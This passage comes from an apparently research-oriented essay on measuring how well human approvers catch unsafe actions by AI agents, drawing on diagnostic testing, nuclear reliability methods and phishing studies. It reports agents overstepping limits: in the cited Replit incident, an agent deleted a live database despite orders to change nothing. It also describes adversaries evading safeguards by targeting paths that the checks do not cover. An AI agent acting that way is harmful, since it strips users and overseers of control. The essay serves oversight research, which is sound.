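*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) found the same effect in human judgement. The same experienced pathologists examined stomach tissue from Portuguese and Mozambican patients for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. With a genetic test as the standard, they detected 100 of 104 infections in the Portuguese sample (96.2%) but 63 of 95 in the Mozambican one (66.3%).

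The likely reason is that the Mozambican patients had fewer bacteria to see. Among the infections both methods detected, 20.6% of the Mozambican ones were mild, compared with 5.0% of the Portuguese ones. The study wasn't an experiment, and the two groups also differed in age, sex and medical history. Still, a hospital that hired these pathologists based on the Portuguese result would have badly misjudged how many infections they would find in Maputo.

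Software that decides which actions to send to an approver is a little like a general practitioner who refers patients to a specialist, because the approver and the specialist both see a selected group. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 tests before and after referral. The tests did not consistently detect a larger share of cases after referral, although researchers have usually expected them to because the disease is more advanced by then. Seven signs and symptoms, such as weight loss as an indication of bowel cancer, detected 3 to 30 percentage points more cases before referral than after it, while ultrasound for sinusitis detected 22 points fewer.

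Many of these differences are uncertain, since the confidence intervals for nearly all the signs and symptoms overlapped. But the results are a reason not to correct an approver's catch rate by guesswork. We can't tell whether her catch rate will rise or fall just from knowing that software has filtered the actions. In the invented set-ups above, it rose with the allow-rule and fell with the filter.

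### Loss of skill under automation

An approver's catch rate can also change over months as she relies more on the agent. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": as a machine takes over more of a job, its human operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so she is less prepared to step in when the machine fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them.

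One way this could happen for approvers is through familiarity with their own projects. A developer who wrote a project's Makefile herself may remember that `make clean` deletes more than the build folder. If an agent wrote the Makefile, she may never have read it. The prompt and the command are the same in both cases, but in the second she may not recognise the danger.

In signal detection terms, her d′ falls. If she blocks 10% of harmless actions throughout, a fall in d′ from 1.5 to 1.0 lowers her catch rate from about 59% to 39%. A company that tested her only when she started using the agent would keep using the higher figure.

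There is still little evidence that this happens with AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper, and much of the research it reviews concerns other kinds of automation, chatbots or people's accounts of their own habits. In one study it cites, experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Those shortcuts could lower a catch rate, but they don't show that the developers had lost any skill.

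Experience could also make approvers better. Strigini and colleagues expect people who use a computer aid to change over time, either becoming complacent or learning to recognise its failures. They also note that readers of mammograms may see too few of the software's misses to notice any change in how often they occur. Approvers may have the same difficulty. Researchers would have to retest the same people with new items after months of use to find out whether their catch rate rises or falls.

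### Human error rates in nuclear power

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants estimate human error using human reliability analysis, which offers an alternative to a single h. One widely used method, SPAR-H, starts from a basic error rate and adjusts it for the conditions. According to an online guide, *SPAR-H*, the basic rate is 1 in 100 for working out what is happening and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out a known procedure. The analyst multiplies this rate by a number for each of eight "performance-shaping factors", which include the available time, stress, the complexity of the task and the operator's experience.

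An analyst could describe approvers in the same way, with factors for the item, the workload and the approver's skill. But simply multiplying these factors works badly because approvers' miss rates are so high. If an approver misses 40% of unsafe actions and the factor for a long session is 3, multiplying gives an impossible miss rate of 120%.

Multiplying odds avoids this problem:

odds of a catch = basic odds × effect of the item × effect of the workload × effect of skill

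Statisticians call this a logistic model. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) used such models to analyse cervical smear tests from 1,781 women. They found that the test's accuracy depended on the woman's age, whether she had the human papillomavirus and where the study took place.

In an invented example, an approver has 4 to 1 odds of catching a visible danger early in a session, which is a catch rate of 80%. Hiding the danger in a script divides the odds by 6, and a long session divides them by 3. When both apply, the odds fall to 4/18, or about 0.22, which is a catch rate of 18%.

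| | Early in the session | After many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Danger visible in the command | 80% | 57% |
| Danger hidden in a script | 40% | 18% |

The model replaces one h with four, and accounting for skill would add more. It also assumes that a long session reduces the odds by the same factor for both kinds of danger. To check this, researchers need results for all four combinations. If they test hidden dangers only early in the session and visible ones only late, they can't tell whether 18% is right.

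Analysts should borrow the structure of these methods but not the numbers. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, noted that SPAR-H's own documentation doesn't make clear where its multipliers came from. The same is true of THERP, an older method whose handbook dates from 1983. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that THERP's developers assigned the key values without a documented basis and recommended revising them, but that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

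Those values concern what happens to the second of two safeguards when the first has failed. If k is the chance of a human error on its own and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1, THERP's equations amount to

chance of error after an earlier failure = a + (1 − a) × k

With k = 1 − h, this becomes a simple rule for approvers:

catch rate after an earlier failure = (1 − a) × h

THERP has five levels of dependence, with a equal to 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. Applied to Anthropic's counts, they predict the following results for the 116 commands that the classifier allowed:

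| Dependence | a | Testers' predicted catch rate | Commands missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 13.6% | 100 |
| Low | 5% | 12.9% | 101 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 11.6% | 103 |
| High | 50% | 6.8% | 108 |
| Complete | 100% | 0% | 116 |

Both actually missed 110 commands, which corresponds to an a of about 62%. The data are consistent with values from roughly 20% to 80%, but not with independence. THERP was designed for operators performing one task after another, so its labels may not suit a person who checks what software has allowed. The equation still lets an analyst estimate a range of catch rates when the person and the software may share blind spots.

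Yang and Park estimated a from the mistakes of student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. Every pair had only one or two sessions in which both actions failed, so each estimate is based on little data, and the eight together can't show how often mistakes are independent. Still, they don't support choosing one level and applying it everywhere.

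Newer methods from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, put more weight on why people fail. In one of them, IDHEAS-ECA, analysts assess separately whether an operator could fail to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the decision or coordinate with another team. In its companion guidance on dependence, the NRC has analysts ask how an earlier failure changes the situation in which the next person acts.

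The same questions would help with approvers. If an approver misses a dangerous script because she didn't open it, displaying its contents might help. If she read it and didn't understand it, she may need training or a better explanation. If she understood it but thought the user had agreed to it, these remedies won't help much. With a single value of h, all three count as the same miss.

### How the conclusion changes with h

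An analyst who can't measure h for every situation can at least find out how much the conclusion depends on it. Suppose a safety argument requires that no more than 30% of unsafe actions slip through, and the system sends 90% of them to the approver. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest catch rate that will do:

h ≥ (1 − limit) ÷ s = 0.70 ÷ 0.90 = 77.8%

The invented approver who catches 90% of blatant actions, 65% of middling ones and 20% of subtle ones meets this requirement on one mix of actions and fails it on the others:

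| Mix of unsafe actions reaching her | h | Share slipping through | Meets the 30% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' test, mostly blatant | 78% | 29.8% | Yes |
| Even | 58% | 47.8% | No |
| Real use, mostly subtle | 40.5% | 63.6% | No |
| Only subtle | 20% | 82.0% | No |

Testing more people wouldn't reveal the problem. With 20,000 decisions on unsafe items, the 95% interval around 78% would be less than a point and a half wide, but it would still apply to the researchers' mix of unsafe actions. An adversary who chose the actions could push h towards the value in the bottom row.

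The analyst also cannot simply assume that the approver will be careful enough to catch 77.8% of unsafe actions, because any h in a safety argument implies a false-block rate. If the approver's d′ for the actions that reach her is 1.5, she would have to block about 23% of harmless actions to catch that many unsafe ones. If it is 1.0, she would have to block about 41%.

Comparisons between designs are sometimes more reliable than absolute figures. Suppose design A sends 90% of unsafe actions to the approver and design B sends 60%. If h is the same for both, A is safer whatever h is. But A will usually send more harmless actions too, and the extra prompts may tire the approver and lower h. If she catches 40% of the unsafe actions she sees under A and 65% under B, then 64% of all unsafe actions get through under A and 61% under B, so B is slightly safer.

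A remains the better choice as long as her catch rate under A is more than two-thirds of her rate under B, because 0.60 ÷ 0.90 is two-thirds. If an analyst reports that threshold, researchers can test it by running both designs with the same kinds of unsafe action and checking whether the heavier workload lowers approvers' catch rate by more than a third.

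## Choosing, weighting and counting the items

A safety argument needs the approver's catch rate for the unsafe actions that will reach her in real use. How closely a study estimates this rate depends largely on choices researchers make before recruiting participants.

### Stating the target population

"Unsafe agent actions" is too broad a population for any test to represent. A usable definition specifies the agent, its settings, its users and the period. One example is "unsafe actions that this coding agent, in its default mode, would ask professional developers to approve in early 2027, excluding attacks". The definition also needs a rule for what counts as unsafe, since people may disagree about actions such as an unrequested call to an airport.

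In *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, Matteucci and Neumann (2026) divide the conditions of an experiment into fixed and random factors. Researchers choose the values of a fixed factor and make claims only about those values. They sample the values of a random factor because they want their results to hold for values they didn't test. In most approver studies, the product and its settings are fixed, while the people and the items are random. The results of a study of Claude Code in Manual mode can therefore apply to Manual mode actions that weren't in the test, but not directly to Codex.

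### Finding the items

Researchers can take items from four sources, each with different gaps.

| Source | Main strength | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logged approval prompts | Real prompts and history, in their real proportions | Rare dangers, and failures of agents not yet in use |
| Replicated incidents | Harm that really happened | Harm nobody noticed or reported, and actions that approvers blocked |
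| Written cases | Dangers that haven't occurred yet | Whatever the writer didn't think of |
| Adversarial cases | The approver's weak points | Ordinary accidents, and how often attacks happen |

Only logs can show how common each kind of unsafe action is, but finding enough examples in them takes work. If one prompt in 1,000 is unsafe, researchers would have to check about 60,000 prompts to find 60 unsafe ones. Software can pick out likely candidates, but it may miss some of the same actions that people miss, so researchers also need to check a random sample of the prompts it did not flag. They should keep the actions that users blocked as well as those that users approved. Even a small log study can show what share of the test each kind of action should make up, and most of the items themselves can come from other sources.

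*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests AI models that check the actions of computer-use agents, which click and type as a person would. Of its 324 proposed actions, 49 came from an agent's ordinary work and 58 from tasks to which the researchers had added a hazard. For the rest, the researchers interrupted an agent partway through a task and had another model invent a new task and propose the next step. They asked that model for an ordinary task in 112 cases and a subtly unsafe one in 105.

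Human annotators then labelled every action, and their labels often differed from the intended ones. They judged 17 of the 105 actions intended to be unsafe to be merely unrelated to the user's task, and 19 of the 112 ordinary actions to be unsafe. Researchers who write items for approvers should therefore not label them by intention alone.

A checker can get many items in this set right by noticing that an action has nothing to do with the task, because none of the 49 actions from ordinary work is unsafe and none of the 217 invented continuations is a correct next step. A test of people should avoid this weakness. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model overall, labelled all 49 ordinary actions correctly but only half of the 58 from tasks with added hazards, where safe and unsafe actions came from the same kind of session.

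Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also discarded invented actions that were too similar to earlier ones. This makes a set more varied, but the number of items of each kind no longer reflects how often that kind occurs. Researchers who remove duplicates from logs should first record how many there were.

### Keeping the agent's text and history

The annotators for *OSGuard* saw the same information the AI checker would: the user's instruction, the screen and the proposed action. The researchers withheld the invented task behind the action because a checker should judge an action against the user's goal, not the proposer's stated intent.

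Approvers should likewise see what the product would show them. Researchers should save each item with the agent's text, the session history and any files an approver could open, even if they later vary the text as in the four-version design described earlier. If they have to remove private details, they can replace a real customer's name with an invented one of the same kind, so that the item still looks like part of someone's work.

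Whoever labels the items needs more information than the approver has. A labeller who sees only `make clean && make` might mark a dangerous item as harmless. Running the action in a sandbox and checking what changed gives a more reliable label.

### How ROGUE-AI builds matched controls

ROGUE-AI, which rebuilds reported incidents offline, labels harm in this way. Its matched controls are also a good model for approver studies. Wang, Alam and colleagues distinguish the cue, which makes an action attractive to the agent, from the hazard, which makes the action harmful. A matched control removes only the hazard. In the Replit case, the cue is the broken search function, which gives the agent a reason to run the tests. The hazard is that the tests use the live database.

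The effect of the hazard is then the difference between two rates:

effect = share of runs that end in harm with the hazard − share that end in harm without it

For this difference to test the reported cause, a replication has to meet five conditions.

| Condition | Check |
|---|---|
| The hazard can cause the harm | A deliberately reckless script, and a model told to act recklessly, both trigger it |
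| The harm can't happen without the hazard | The same reckless runs do no harm in the control |
| The two versions differ only in the hazard | Code compares their files, tools and prompts |
| Ordinary work leads to the hazard | A model from another company works through the task |
| The replication adds nothing to the report | A card links each element to a sentence in the report |

When the hazard is an instruction planted by an attacker, the control has neutral text of the same length in the same place, so a document's length doesn't reveal which version it is. Matching the length would matter for human readers too.

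In a trial with 26 builds, the reviews and checks rejected all eight faulty ones but also 11 of the 18 sound ones. In seven of the replications that reproduced the reported harm, no control passed the comparison of files, tools and prompts, so something besides the hazard may have contributed to the difference between replication and control. Researchers would have to repair or drop those seven. Many replications also have a second control that removes the cue as well as the hazard. Approvers might recognise this control as harmless more easily, so including it could inflate their d′.

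One result suggests that researchers should build more than one item from each incident. When another model rebuilt tests of 11 incidents from the same records without seeing the originals, only six of the rebuilt tests matched the originals on whether the incident repeated. These were tests of agents, but two researchers who turn the same news report into an item for people could easily produce items of very different difficulty.

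### Showing the replications to people

No people took part in the ROGUE-AI tests, and the replications would need several changes before an approver could judge them.

The study first has to find the right moment to pause. ROGUE-AI checks for harm at the end of a session, but an approver has to judge a single action before it happens. ROGUE-AI already solves part of this problem. To study why agents caused harm, it cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the model choose that step again. An approval prompt could appear at the same point. If an earlier action, such as installing a malicious add-on, made the harm possible, the study should pause there too.

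The action has to appear as it would in a real product. In ROGUE-AI, a model proposes one action per turn in plain text, and a typical session lasts 3 to 12 turns, depending on the model. A human approver needs to see the product's own approval prompt, after enough routine prompts to make the session realistic. She must also be able to open the project's files, since the prompt for `make test` doesn't reveal the danger.

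A participant would also need to know what the original user knew. Lemkin had told Replit's agent many times to change nothing without permission, and someone who had given those orders would probably be wary. Incident reports often omit such conversations, and ROGUE-AI fills the gaps with neutral details. This is reasonable in a test of cause and effect, but it could remove context that would make a person suspicious. Researchers could write several plausible histories for each incident and check whether the catch rate depends on which history people see.

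Some replications also use a simulated user who confirms or refuses actions, whom a study would have to replace with the participant. None of the 135 sessions with the simulated user ended in harm, but this isn't evidence that human approval works as well, because the simulated user approves only what the task asked for. Even with this reliable approver, agents may have finished fewer tasks. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with the simulated user and 94 of 234 (40%) without any safeguard, although the two groups contained different tasks.

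A few items may be unsuitable for human participants. In two replications, a malicious mail server copies every message, so any email the agent sends counts as harm. An approver could prevent this only by refusing all email or by discovering that the server was malicious. Participants may also recognise famous incidents. When the researchers showed three models the opening of each replication and asked which incident it was based on, the models answered correctly for only 12 of the 108. Researchers should ask human participants the same question at the end of the study.

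### Rating difficulty before the test

Companies that test their staff with fake phishing emails have long had a similar problem. Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment, and companies usually measure the click rate, the share of recipients who do so. A presentation by NIST, the US standards agency, lists click rates from 3.2% to 49.3% for different emails. If a company's click rate falls from 20% to 5%, its staff may be better trained, or the later email may have been easier to spot.

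NIST's Phish Scale rates how hard a phishing email is to recognise, so that companies can interpret their click rates. For one of the rating's two parts, a rater counts the cues in the email. *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) lists 23 types of cue, such as spelling mistakes, a disguised link or a generic greeting. More cues make an email easier to recognise.

The second part, premise alignment, is how well the email fits the recipients' work. The rater gives each of five elements an even score from 0 to 8:

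alignment = workplace process + relevance to the job + fit with current events + worry about not clicking − relevant training or warnings

Suppose a fake late-payment notice sent to a finance department scores 8, 8, 2 and 6 on the first four elements and 4 on the last. Its alignment is 20, which counts as strong. If the notice contains only seven cues, the scale rates it very difficult.

| Cues | Weak alignment (10 or less) | Medium (11–17) | Strong (18 or more) |
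|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| 9–14 | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| 15 or more | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) applied the scale at a financial technology company, where 12,511 employees each received one of 19 fake emails. Two members of the security staff had independently rated each email's difficulty, with a third to help settle disagreements. Neither of two training courses had a significant overall effect on click rates. Employees clicked on 7.0% of easy emails, 8.7% of medium ones and 15.0% of hard ones. Rozema and Davis point out that a company could therefore reach a target such as a 2% click rate by choosing easy emails.

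The ratings predicted behaviour, but the study supports the scale less strongly than its size suggests. The raters' labels don't always follow the scale. They rated a fake delivery-failure notice easy, although its 13 cues and high alignment should make it very difficult. They rated one other email easy and another medium, although both had 16 cues and high alignment. The comparison between difficulty levels also rests on 19 emails, although the statistical test counts more than 12,000 people.

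A click rate also differs somewhat from a miss rate, because someone who doesn't click may have recognised the trick or never opened the email. The study included no legitimate emails, so it couldn't measure a false-block rate. An approver's decisions are easier to interpret because she has to answer the prompt before the agent continues.

Difficulty scales can also go out of date. Rozema and Davis warn that AI can now write convincing phishing emails without the flaws that the scale counts. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research*, a 2026 collection of synthetic phishing emails, contains few grammatical errors because realistic attacks on companies often lack them. A scale for approval prompts that gave too much weight to crude commands such as `rm -rf /` would likewise go out of date as agents improved.

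A similar scale for approvers could combine the warning signs on the screen with how well the action fits the task. For example, deleting a large folder fits a request for more disk space but looks odd after a request to correct spelling. Judges should rate each item before the test, independently of each other and of the people running the study. They also need to know the approvers' work, as Dawkins and Jacobs advise for premise alignment. If the judges also rate a sample of real unsafe actions from logs, researchers can check whether the unsafe actions in the test are easier or harder to spot than real ones.

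### Reporting attacks separately

Studies should report results for attacks separately, because an adversary can change the mix after seeing which actions people approve. Researchers can imitate this by running a pilot, finding the actions that people most often allow, and writing new attacks that use the same weakness. ROGUE-AI does something similar with software safeguards. For example, when a check blocked certain web paths, an adapted version of the test put the data at a path the check didn't cover. Across all checks on the agent's tools, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 3 of 144 ordinary sessions and 7 of 69 adapted ones.

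The lowest catch rate measured for any item matters most against an adversary, but it is partly due to chance, because an item can get a low rate when careless participants happen to review it. Researchers should retest the items with the lowest rates on new participants and report the second result.

### Why more people don't make up for few items

An approver's decision on an item depends partly on how easy the item is, partly on how careful she is, and partly on everything else, such as a moment's distraction. In a fully crossed design, where every person judges every item, these contribute separately to the uncertainty of the average catch rate:

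variance of the average ≈ (item variance ÷ K) + (person variance ÷ N) + (residual variance ÷ NK)

K is the number of unsafe items and N is the number of people. The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average. Adding people shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged.

Suppose the standard deviation in catch rates is 0.25 between items, 0.15 between people and 0.40 for everything else. The figure for items is close to the 0.23 between the six tasks in the code-review experiment, although part of that 0.23 was chance.

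| Items | People | Decisions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 300 | 0.107 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 0.102 |
| 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 0.039 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 0.033 |

With six items, recruiting twenty times as many people barely improves precision, because the standard error can't fall below 0.25 ÷ √6, or about 0.10. A rough 95% interval therefore extends at least 20 percentage points either side of the result. With sixty items, the lower limit on the standard error is about 0.03. Fifty people who each judge sixty items give a far more precise estimate than 1,000 people who each judge six, and make half as many decisions.

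Ignoring the item term can also produce false discoveries. Frossard and Renaud (2020), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, imagine many laboratories that each choose their own pictures and measure how quickly people recognise a landscape. Each laboratory then compares the times for pictures with an odd number of bytes and pictures with an even number. Whether the number is odd or even can't affect recognition, but in any set of pictures, one group will happen to be slightly easier. With enough participants, nearly every laboratory would find a statistically significant difference, half in one direction and half in the other.

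Frossard and Renaud cite simulations by Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) in which the rate of such false positives rose as high as 100% as participants were added. The remedy is a statistical model that treats the items, as well as the participants, as a random sample, as Clark argued for words. Researchers who compare three deletions with three data transfers need such a model, or they may mistake peculiarities of the six items for a general difference between deletions and data transfers.

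Comparing two approval prompts on the same items is easier, but if a new prompt helps with some items and not others, researchers still need many items to estimate its average benefit.

Showing one person sixty unsafe items would make danger unrealistically common in the session, so researchers can give each person only one or two among many routine prompts. With the same assumed variances, the standard error is about 0.035 if 1,000 people each judge one of the sixty items, only slightly higher than if all 1,000 judged all sixty.

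Near-copies add less information than separate items. Suppose researchers make sixty items from six templates, and 80% of the item variance lies between templates. The standard error is then at least

√(0.05 ÷ 6 + 0.0125 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.09

which is not much better than using six items. A report should therefore give the number of underlying incidents or templates as well as the number of items.

A person's response to one item can also affect their response to similar items later. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied 19,341 university employees over 17 fake phishing campaigns. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those, they estimated that a click, together with the training page it triggered,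 raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The effect was stronger when the two emails used similar persuasion cues. Approver studies can limit such effects by randomising the order, giving similar items to different people and withholding feedback until the end.

To decide how many items they need, researchers can run a pilot and estimate how much catch rates vary between items. They should subtract the variation expected by chance from this estimate. If catch rates have a standard deviation of 0.25 across items, researchers need at least 25 items for a standard error of 0.05 and about 70 for one of 0.03. Matteucci and Neumann propose a more general version, in which researchers test a batch of conditions, estimate how many they need in total, and continue until they have enough.

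### Reweighting to a different mix

If researchers know the real item mix, they can correct for a test with different proportions by giving each item a weight:

weight = share of that kind in real use ÷ share of that kind in the test

In the earlier example, each blatant item gets a weight of 0.14 (10% ÷ 70%), each middling item 1.5 (30% ÷ 20%) and each subtle item 6 (60% ÷ 10%). These weights turn the test's 78% into the 40.5% for real use.

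The correction makes the result less precise because the result then depends heavily on a few items. In a 60-item test, only six items are subtle, and after the correction those six determine 60% of the result. The table assumes that items of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 0.20 and that the study has enough participants to make other sources of error negligible.

| Blatant, middling and subtle items | Weighted catch rate | Standard error |
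|---|---|---|
| 42, 12 and 6 | 40.5% | 5.2 points |
| 20, 20 and 20 | 40.5% | 3.0 points |
| 6, 18 and 36 | 40.5% | 2.6 points |

Researchers who don't yet know the real mix of unsafe actions can use equal numbers of each kind. They lose little precision if most real actions turn out to be subtle, and others can reweight the results for their own products. The false-block rate needs separate weights, based on the mix of harmless actions.

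Wang, Huang and Han (2025), in *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling*, studied the same problem with people instead of items. An experiment on the social network WeChat tested a new way to rank search results on 333,870 users. The new ranking seemed to work for the first four days but had no significant effect after nine. Frequent users tend to enter such experiments first, and the new ranking probably suited them better. Weighting could correct for this once every type of user had a reasonable chance of being in the sample, but the researchers warn that bias is unavoidable before then.

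Weighting cannot correct for a kind of action that is missing from the test, because there are no decisions about it to count more heavily. A kind's weight is its share of real use divided by its share of the test, so a kind that makes up 25% of real use and 0% of the test would have a weight of 25 divided by zero. Increasing the weight of other kinds helps only if approvers treat the missing kind in the same way.

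### Bounds when the mix is unknown

If researchers don't know the real mix of unsafe actions, they can say only that the overall catch rate lies between the lowest and highest rates for the kinds of action they tested, here 20% and 90%. This assumes that they tested every kind and that approvers behave at work as they did in the test.

Partial information narrows the range. Suppose logs suggest that 10% to 40% of unsafe actions are blatant and 30% to 60% are subtle, and the rest are middling. The overall catch rate is lowest with as many subtle and as few blatant actions as possible:

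0.10 × 90% + 0.30 × 65% + 0.60 × 20% = 40.5%

It is highest with the opposite mix:

0.40 × 90% + 0.30 × 65% + 0.30 × 20% = 61.5%

Every catch rate in this range would be high enough for a safety argument that requires 35%, before allowing for sampling error, but none would be high enough for one that requires 77.8%.

Untested kinds widen the range. If u is their share of real unsafe actions and C is the weighted catch rate for the rest, then

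(1 − u) × C ≤ overall catch rate ≤ (1 − u) × C + u

Suppose the 40.5% applies to single actions, but a quarter of real unsafe actions are violations spread over several steps, which the researchers didn't test. The overall catch rate could then be anywhere from 30.4%, if approvers caught none of the multi-step violations, to 55.4%, if they caught all of them. Testing more people on the original items would not narrow this 25-point range. Adding ten multi-step items would reduce this uncertainty to about 4 points either way, if their catch rates had a standard deviation of 0.25.

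### What to report with a catch rate

A published catch rate should come with enough detail for someone else to judge which actions it covers and recalculate it for another use:

- The target population, including the agent's version and settings, and the rule for calling an action unsafe.
- The source of each item, how the researchers selected it, and which kinds of action they left out.
- The number of unsafe items, matched controls, underlying incidents or templates, and people.
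- What approvers saw and could look up, including the agent's text and the session history.
- The share of unsafe items, the length of the session, and what participants knew about the study's purpose.
- Catch rates and false-block rates for each kind and each item, along with the judges' difficulty ratings and how well the judges agreed.
- Results for attacks, separate from those for accidents.
- The weights behind any overall rate, the evidence for them, and an interval that allows for the choice of both items and people.

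Researchers should also publish the items, or give them to independent reviewers if publication would help attackers. For the invented 60-item test with only six subtle items, the main result might read: "We estimate that developers would block 41% of single accidental unsafe actions in this product's default mode (95% interval 30% to 51%, 60 items). We did not test violations spread over several steps."
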